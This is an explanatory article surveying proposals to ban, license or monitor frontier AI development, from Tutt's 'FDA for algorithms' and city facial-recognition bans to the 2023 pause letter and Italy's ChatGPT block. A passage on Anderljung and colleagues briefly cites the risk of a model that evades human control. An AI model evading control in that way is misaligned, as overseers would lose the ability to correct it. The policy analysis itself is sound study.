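# Proposals to ban, license or monitor AI development, and why they were rejected or revived

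## What bans, licences and monitoring regimes require

Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed that governments ban certain kinds of AI development, require licences for them, or track the specialised chips used to train large models. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, such as GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Few of the proposals became law. Some were vetoed, governments withdrew or revoked others, and many never came to a vote, though several returned to the US Congress in 2026.

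Supporters argue that the usual remedy, penalising a company after its product has hurt someone, comes too late for this technology. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation*: a model can develop dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used, and copies can spread through theft, leaks or open release. They worried, for example, about a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model that evades human control. Opponents doubt that the risks are so large, or fear that such rules would slow useful work and entrench the biggest firms.

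### What each instrument makes unlawful

Suppose a company plans to train a large model. A ban makes the training illegal. A licensing rule makes it illegal to start training, or to release the model, until a public authority approves. A monitoring regime lets the company start without approval and requires only that it keep the authorities informed, for instance by reporting the training run and admitting inspectors.

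A ban may cover one use of AI, one kind of system, or all training above a certain scale. A pause or moratorium is a ban meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as proof that the technology is safe. If nobody can say what would satisfy the condition, the pause is hard to tell from a permanent ban.

Licensing rules differ in when a company needs permission. A licence to deploy a model resembles the approval a drug company needs before selling a new medicine. A licence to develop a model is a stronger demand and has fewer precedents, but Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be necessary as well. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and contractors use it long before the public does, and a company might keep a powerful model in-house permanently. The precedents Anderljung and colleagues found include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate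 before test flights, and dangerous pathogens, whose handlers in the US must register with the government and submit to inspections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes what permission at both stages would involve, based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving new aircraft designs. Before training, the company applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how capable the model will become during training, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During supervised training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment for each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.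 If they pass, the regulator issues conditions for release, and obligations continue after release.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the proposal's weak point is its list of requirements. An aircraft regulator knows what load a wing must bear, but somebody still had to specify what requirements a frontier model must meet to be ready for release, and then devise reliable experiments to show that it meets each one. Without those, a licensing authority can base its decision on little except its own caution or the company's assurances.

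Light monitoring regimes include know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to identify and record who rents their chips, and reporting rules, which require developers to tell the government about large training runs. Much heavier regimes include registers of every AI chip, inspections of data centres and monitoring devices built into the hardware. Critics call these heavier forms surveillance.

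Some proposals could count as either licensing or monitoring. Government testing of a model before release is in effect licensing if the testers can refuse the release, and a form of monitoring if they can only inspect the model and report.

### The milder instruments

Legislators who don't want bans, licences or monitoring can choose weaker tools. They can require a company to publish a safety plan describing how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. They can also require incident reports when something goes wrong, and audits in which an outsider checks the company's conduct against a plan or a standard. Anderljung and colleagues also list voluntary certification, protection for whistleblowers, and fines or public naming for firms that break the rules.

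Liability imposes no requirements in advance. A person who suffers harm sues, and a court decides whether the company should pay. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) favours a version of the Hand formula, an American negligence test. A company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $1 million safeguard would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should have paid for the safeguard. The formula works well for harms that courts see often but badly for an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody knows the probability and no defendant could pay for the loss.

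Licensing differs from milder tools, such as liability or a duty to publish, mainly in how it handles doubt about whether a model is safe. A licensing regime keeps the model off the market while doubt remains, whereas the milder tools allow its release and let experience settle the question. Much of the argument over licensing is about whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

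### Measuring a training run

Any rule aimed at frontier models has to distinguish the few models it covers from the thousands it doesn't. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

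The numbers are too large to mean much until one turns them into machines and days. The research organisation Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, an estimate that it marks as low-precision and derives from the hardware and the length of training. Round that to 2×10^25. For the speed of a chip, take the H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. When Meta trained the largest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each H100 performed between 380 and 430 trillion useful operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. So 4×10^14 a second is a fair working figure, and 10,000 such chips perform 4×10^18 operations a second together. The sum is then:

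2×10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4×10^14) = 5×10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

OpenAI's actual GPT-4 run took longer, between 90 and 100 days according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Meta trained its model with 3.8×10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, which by the same arithmetic would take a little over two months without interruption. Lee calculated that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or roughly one every 31 hours.

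*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why this measure appeals to lawmakers. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the design of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text), then multiply by six. Meta's model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 operations, the total that Meta reported. An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. A cloud company can therefore check a customer's declaration without seeing the customer's code or data. Because computing costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations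 cost about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price that they call optimistic.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, though. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risks, but these correlations are loose. Refinements made after training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. There is also disagreement about which compute to count. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Fixed thresholds also become outdated because the number of models above them keeps growing, as Epoch AI has warned.

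Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, with tests of the model's abilities deciding what happens next. That suits a reporting rule or a licence, where the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter only has to file some paperwork or an application. It works much less well for a ban, because if the law forbids all training above a threshold, there is no model to test afterwards and the decision rests entirely on a crude measure.

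### Why a ban or a licence needs monitoring

A company that breaks a ban or trains without a licence will not report it, so the authority has to find the run by other means. The run in the GPT-4 example uses about 14 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Detection is possible because that is far too much computing to hide in an office, but demanding because the run is much easier to hide in a large data centre that is busy with other work.

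*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of the jobs on its machines and shows that a large enough share of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. Inspectors can test an entry by repeating part of the declared job at a data centre that both sides trust. The required share rises with the size of the site and the length of the period. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days, so its operator would have to account for more than four-fifths of them before an inspector could rule out a hidden run of GPT-4's size. If the same run were spread over six months, the operator would have to account for about 97%.

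An alternative is to make large training runs physically impossible by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. This also requires inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) envisages certification and oversight of data centres to confirm that the limits are in place, and warns that a developer could split a forbidden run into many small jobs that each obey the rules. Newer training methods weaken the limits further because they need far less traffic between chips. The paper therefore recommends such limits only alongside a direct count of total compute.

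The more ambitious a ban is, the more it requires. A ban on large training runs requires somebody to know where most of the world's AI chips are, and a ban on certain research requires more than that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training methods and training data for forbidden techniques, but says they could do this only on chips that are already monitored, while a violator might work in a small secret data centre. Restrictions on use are even harder to verify, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

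Licences need less monitoring when the applicants are a handful of well-known companies selling models to the public, since they can hardly do so in secret. Internal use is easier to hide, and *Certified Safe* lists it among the main ways of evading a licence. The paper recommends, among other things, better methods of tracking and detecting the use of computing power. Someone who supports a ban or a development licence therefore also has to support some monitoring regime and answer the objections to it.

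### How governments set a proposal aside

"Rejected" covers several different events, and they are not equally good evidence of opposition.

Many proposals never reach a legislature. They exist only as academic papers, open letters or outline frameworks, with no drafted text for legislators to vote on. Others become bills but stall in committee. In the US Congress, a bill normally goes first to a committee, which may take no action on it. The bill then lapses when the two-year Congress ends, though a member can reintroduce it in the next one. Most bills end this way, including many that face little opposition, so stalling in committee is a clearer sign of low priority than of hostility.

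A veto means that a majority in each chamber voted for a bill but the president or governor refused to sign it, as California's governor did with SB 1047 in 2024. Withdrawal means the proposer drops the proposal, often after protests, and it can happen within days. Revocation ends a rule that was already in force. An American president can quickly issue an executive order or revoke a predecessor's, because either takes only a signature.

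Finally, a proposal may be replaced by a weaker one. A licensing plan may return as a duty to publish a safety plan, or a compulsory test as a voluntary one. Supporters and opponents can both claim this as a success, and whether it counts as a defeat depends on the original proposal's main purpose. If that purpose was to let a regulator refuse permission, a duty to publish does not achieve it.

### The dispute over "extreme"

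Critics often describe bans, licences and chip monitoring as extreme. Supporters reject that description, so the following sections use the word only when reporting someone's view. Zhang, who writes about chatbot output rather than the training of frontier models, calls mandatory prohibitions and licensing "unnecessary and even toxic" to competition and innovation, and prefers transparency, traceability and audits.

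People disagree about licensing AI largely because they compare it with different things. A licence looks like a drastic break if the comparison is with ordinary software, which anyone may write and publish without permission. Supporters compare AI with aircraft, medicines, power stations and banks, where licences are routine. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) compares it with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, and argues that early rules in those fields gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. The two weapons comparisons fit poorly with a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day. The comparison with medicines is closer, but even some supporters limit it. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing the models of the day might burden developers more than the risk justified, and reserved the idea for activities with evidence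 of possible large-scale harm.

*Certified Safe* tells the history of drug approval as a warning. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, having tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the regulator 60 days to refuse. Supporters of licensing AI draw the lesson that government should act before people die this time. A sceptic can answer that Congress was responding to a proven harm and knew what test would have caught it.

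## Before 2023: an agency for algorithms, bans on facial recognition, and Bostrom's surveillance argument

The comparison between AI and medicines is older than the proposals to license frontier models. On 14 February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google's engineers were unsure how far the car was to blame. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, began *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) with that accident. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, and Tutt's full article (2017), under the same title, proposed a federal agency that would do the same for some software.

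### Which algorithms, and by what test

Tutt was worried about machine learning, in which programmers give a system data and a goal and it works out its own method. These systems' failures are hard to predict and often hard to explain afterwards. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its programmers could only guess why. If a system like that injured someone, a court would have to decide what counts as negligence by an algorithm, whether the cause was a bug, bad training data or bad luck, and how to divide the blame between the developer, the seller of the data and the user. Tutt thought lawsuits would be too slow to settle these questions.

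Tutt sketched a scale for deciding which algorithms deserve attention. Type 0 is a fixed set of instructions. Type 1 involves some chance but is easy to predict and explain, while Type 2 is a "black box" that may be impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 can pass a Turing test, which he equated with human-level intelligence, and Type 4 can repeatedly improve itself, which he thought was probably a long way off. The agency would leave most software alone but could require approval for the most opaque, complex and dangerous kinds. Developers would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that adequate measures were in place to prevent harmful misuse.

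Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, shown with 95% confidence. To pass, a developer would need roughly 265 million miles without a fatal accident, because a car that only just failed the standard would still have a 5% chance of going that far without one (e^(−1.13 × 2.65) ≈ 0.05). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance. Conditional approval would help a little. Tutt suggested that the agency could approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and penalise anyone who marketed it for other roads.

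Other standards are easier to check. For software that screens job applicants, Tutt proposed that the favoured group must not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%, which a developer could test on past applications. But a general-purpose chatbot, unlike a car or a hiring program, has no single intended use, so "safe and effective for its intended use" gives an examiner little guidance. *Certified Safe* met the same difficulty years later when it tried to list what must be proved about a frontier model.

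Tutt expected critics to call his proposed agency premature and bad for innovation. He replied that regulators might go from "too soon" to "too late" almost immediately. He also argued that some regulation was coming anyway, so the choice was between careful rules and a patchwork written after accidents. He conceded that an agency with broad powers could come under industry influence, but thought inaction was the more likely alternative.

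His main evidence was the FDA's own history. Besides the poisonings of 1937, he cited thalidomide, a sedative that an American manufacturer applied to sell in 1960. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match even cursory animal trials, and during that year doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. This is a better precedent for licensing than the 1937 case, because officials held back a product while its danger was still in doubt. But the manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses, since the law let doctors try unapproved drugs on patients as long as they called it an experiment. An AI licence that covered sales but not trials or internal use would leave a similar gap.

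Congress never created the agency, but the idea and the objections to it returned once chatbots had made AI a political subject. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treated the idea as part of an onslaught of regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* took the model more seriously but warned of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

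### Unlawful until justified

Tutt mainly wanted to know whether an algorithm worked safely. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale also wanted firms to show that a use of AI was justified. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they called their scheme "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess its system's risks and certify the result. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would have to apply to a regulator, such as a data-protection authority, and the system would stay illegal until the regulator approved it.

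The developed version, Malgieri and Pasquale's *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), would require a firm to prove that its AI is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They borrowed the draft EU AI Act's categories of "high-risk" AI, which include AI in cars and medical devices and AI used in hiring, education, policing and border control. They would start with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. They admitted size is an imperfect guide, since a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm.

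Malgieri and Pasquale argued that companies come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that even a ban can hurt people if it comes late. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika, which distressed some users who had grown attached to it. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the decision was right, but said that requiring the company to justify the product before launch would have spared the regulator a choice between two harms.

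Appropriateness is the most contentious of the five requirements. They gave the example of facial recognition, writing that a government might reasonably license it for a database of terrorists' faces but not for ticketing speeders or catching benefit fraud. Many people would agree, but test results can't settle the question as a death rate might for a car. The official has to decide which purposes are worth pursuing, and opponents of licensing fear that discretion.

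It also weakens Malgieri and Pasquale's answer to the free-speech objection. American courts treat many kinds of information processing as speech, and requiring a licence to speak is constitutionally suspect. Malgieri and Pasquale compared their licence to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against the need for safe streets. But a parade permit regulates when and where people march, and an official may not refuse it because the cause seems unworthy. Their case was stronger for credit scoring, where American law already forbids lenders to use race, religion or sex as a factor.

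The EU adopted part of the idea in its AI Act, which requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale. But in most of the high-risk areas the Act lists, the developer does the assessment itself and doesn't need a public official's permission.

### American cities ban facial recognition

Meanwhile several American cities had banned their own employees from using one application of AI, facial recognition. San Francisco was the first, on 14 May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors passed the Stop Secret Surveillance ordinance by eight votes to one. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green, whom police had stopped after a different technology, a number-plate reader, mistook her car for a stolen one.

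Under the ordinance, a department that wants number-plate readers or most other surveillance tools must submit an impact report, go through a public hearing and get the supervisors to approve a policy for their use. Departments cannot seek approval for facial recognition this way. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it "unlawful for any Department to obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, or information obtained from it, on city equipment.

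The ban covers the city's 53 departments but not businesses or private individuals, and police can still use footage from private cameras, as Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* reported. The airport and the port are exempt because they are federally regulated. A department that receives a facial match without asking for one does not break the law if it logs the event. The ban also had little immediate effect on the police, since the department said it was not using facial recognition, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*.

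Even so, the wording covered too much, including phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors added exceptions. A department may keep a device with built-in facial recognition if it did not acquire the device for that purpose, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. Before buying a new one, it must state in writing that the product is unavailable without the feature and that its other functions are essential to the city's work.

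Supporters gave constitutional reasons as well as practical ones. A proposal before the Berkeley City Council (2019) argued that facial recognition removes the human and judicial element from the warrant system, which requires the government to justify a search and keep it narrow. Software can identify everyone who passes on a street, far more people than an officer could follow.

In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the city's permission rule by passing Proposition E. Under the measure, police may use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and may continue after that unless the supervisors reject it. The ban on facial recognition survived because it applies regardless of the rest of the chapter.

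Elsewhere, lawmakers loosened the bans themselves within two years. New Orleans prohibited police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a steep rise in homicides, the city council allowed police to request searches when investigating violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without prior authorisation from the state legislature. A year later the legislature gave general permission to use it for a list of purposes, provided the software scored at least 98% for accuracy in federal tests. Opponents of the restrictions could point to unsolved murders, while the harms the restrictions prevented, such as wrongful arrests and a loss of anonymity, were hard to see.

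### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Parliament tried to go further than the American cities. In June 2023 it voted for a complete ban on "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which means using faces or other bodily features to identify people as they pass. The European Commission's original draft had allowed exceptions for the police, and national governments wanted to keep them. That December, negotiators largely sided with the governments.

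Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has forbidden police to use live biometric identification in public places except for three purposes. They may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police can rely on an exception only where their country's law provides for it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

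San Francisco's exceptions mostly cover departments that have facial recognition technology but don't use it. The exceptions in the EU's AI Act let police use it in the cases they care about most, so for police the ban works much like a licence. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but permits under conditions.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks people have not drawn a black ball so far because they have been lucky.

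He illustrates the danger by altering the history of nuclear weapons. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain why without giving away the secret, and scientists abroad would find it anyway. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some would remain. Since a few people in any large population want to destroy a city, many cities would be destroyed.

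The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

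Cheap weapons are only one kind of black ball. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or give millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as with a much worse form of global warming. It might also carry a risk that nobody notices until it is too late. Better policing would do little about hidden risks or a state's reasons to strike first.

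Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He finds limited promise in the first two. He argues that halting invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. If one person in a million would use a black ball, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people, and changing the motives of nine-tenths of them would still leave 800.

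The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes sufficient policing as a "high-tech panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone would wear a necklace-like "freedom tag" with cameras pointing in several directions, and AI would monitor the recordings at "freedom centers", according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a press account reposted on a mailing list, gives his estimate that fitting everyone with a $140 tag would cost less than 1% of world output. For 7.7 billion people that comes to about $1.1 trillion. This was slightly more than 1% of world output in 2019 at market exchange rates, and it falls below 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. For the comparison with annual output to be fair, the $140 also has to cover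 a year of monitoring, not just a one-off payment for hardware.

### His reservations, and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He said that any decision about surveillance would also have to take other considerations into account. He later told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general capacity to deal with black balls would require.

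Critics of the panopticon mainly fear that it could entrench a tyranny, because no opposition could organise against a government that saw and heard everything. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes this argument, and a commenter replied that Bostrom would agree about the danger. Bostrom weighs that danger against the protection surveillance offers, which is a stronger reason for it the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He argues that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

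That comparison is reasonable if the danger is known. But Bostrom also says that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist before anyone invents the dangerous technology. People would have to give up their privacy and accept some risk of permanent tyranny without knowing whether such a technology is possible.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes the premises of Bostrom's argument, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development may not continue. Bostrom would reply to the first point that a few people are sufficient if the weapon is easy to make. If it takes rare skill or equipment, fewer people could use it, and monitoring the laboratories and suppliers may be enough.

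Bostrom himself suggests such limited measures for biology. Governments could monitor staff in some laboratories, require licences for amateur experiments, and replace the open sale of DNA synthesis machines with a service from a few closely watched providers. No government has built the panopticon, but later proposals to make cloud companies record who rents their AI chips closely resemble this narrower approach. Opponents of chip tracking still later accused its supporters of building a surveillance state.

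## Spring 2023: the six-month pause letter and Italy's block on ChatGPT

Four years after Bostrom wrote about technologies that nobody had yet invented, some prominent AI researchers thought a dangerous one might be only a few training runs away. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, they called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute, founded in 2014, is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

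### What the signatories wanted

The pause would have covered only the training of the largest models. Companies could have kept selling the systems they already had, and most AI research could have continued. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but they named no inspector or compute threshold. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

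During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, certify models, assign liability for harm and pay for safety research. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute addressed governments directly in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023).

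Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the news broke on 29 March, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed, but the letter lacked the signatures of the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to do most of the pausing.

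### Yudkowsky's demand for a halt without an end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, although the institute's executive director signed. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he argued that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people, under present conditions everyone on Earth would most likely die. He thought that making such a system safe could take 30 years or more, and that researchers could not learn by trial and error because the first serious failure would kill them.

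He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," he wrote, as quoted by Futurism. (GPUs are AI chips such as the H100.) States would limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower that limit as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

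Yudkowsky's proposal is far more drastic than the letter, but also more complete. He said how governments would find violators and what they would do to them, whereas the letter left both questions open. Some readers found the airstrikes shocking, but they illustrate what a worldwide ban might require if a powerful state refused to join. His case for using such force depends on his near-certainty that the alternative is extinction, a claim most of the letter's signatories did not make.

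### Was six months too short, or too long?

Critics called six months arbitrary. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that building new rules would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said that a pause could help create the political will to do it. That is a reasonable defence of a short pause as a political signal, but it leaves unclear when training could have resumed. The letter asked for "at least" six months, and nobody knew how to show that a model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

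The institute's precedent was a halt in research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists stopped some of these experiments in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed on rules for resuming them. The biologists who called for the halt did such experiments themselves, and few had a product to sell. The AI companies were competing for customers, and their leaders had not asked to stop.

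Others feared that rivals, especially in China, would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that. This may have been true, but the argument applies only to a short pause, and the institute had just conceded that the necessary work would take longer than six months. Yudkowsky's ban would have needed China's agreement from the start, and campaigners who proposed treaties in 2025 faced the same problem.

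### The hardware overhang

A subtler objection is that a pause would stop training but not chip manufacturing. Companies would accumulate better hardware and could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. Society would then face one big jump in AI ability instead of several small steps, with less chance to notice problems along the way. This is called a "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang". OpenAI had made a version of the argument a month earlier, in the same statement on artificial general intelligence that the letter quoted in support of a pause. OpenAI suggested that developing such systems sooner might slow later progress, because there would be less spare computing power.

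A six-month pause would have had a modest effect. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in six months. GPT-4 used perhaps 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so companies had already made much larger jumps.

After a ten-year pause, however, the first training run could be about a million times larger (4^10) if compute kept growing fourfold a year. That estimate is surely too high, because much of the growth came from companies spending more on chips, and they would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. If spending stayed flat and a dollar bought twice as much computing every two and a half years, the jump would be 16-fold. Researchers could also discover more efficient methods during the pause, which would add to the jump.

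Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on training compute avoids this problem as long as the ban holds, because it sets no date when developers can all resume. But if the ban collapsed after many years, the overhang would make the collapse more dangerous. The objection is therefore weak against the letter's six-month pause and much stronger against a long pause that ends suddenly.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

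Critics also pointed out that nobody could verify a ban on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", because developers don't know exactly how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. The institute answered that training compute was a good proxy and that the pause could apply above some threshold. But it didn't propose a number, and OpenAI had declined to publish how much compute GPT-4 used, so its rivals could only guess the limit. Governments also had no right to inspect data centres to check compliance. A voluntary pause would have required companies to take each other's word, which they had reason to doubt.

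### The harms that already existed

Some of the letter's angriest critics also worried about AI. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had written the first paper the letter cites. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. The institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported rules against discrimination and misleading claims. The critics were right about the pause itself, which would have left every existing chatbot on the market. Only the accompanying measures, such as liability and audits, could have addressed those products.

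### Nobody paused

No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not say it was complying with the letter. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

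On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to stop anything. The Future of Life Institute (2023) complained the same day that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". When the six months ran out in September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk. It is fair to say the letter had some influence on public debate, but it did not bring about the pause it called for.

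### Italy restricts ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, did stop an AI product that spring, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. On 20 March a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

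The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms.

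Altman said OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported, and the company blocked access from Italy. The Garante's president had signed the order alone under an emergency procedure. The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why it was urgent, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list. The full board ratified the order on 8 April.

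OpenAI met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the restriction if the company met certain conditions. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) sets out nine, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest", rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

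*ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had published a new privacy notice and a form for objections, and it asked new users for their date of birth, though a child could still enter a false one. The company said it was still researching how to handle corrections and invited people to send requests. None of the conditions concerned dangerous abilities, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model.

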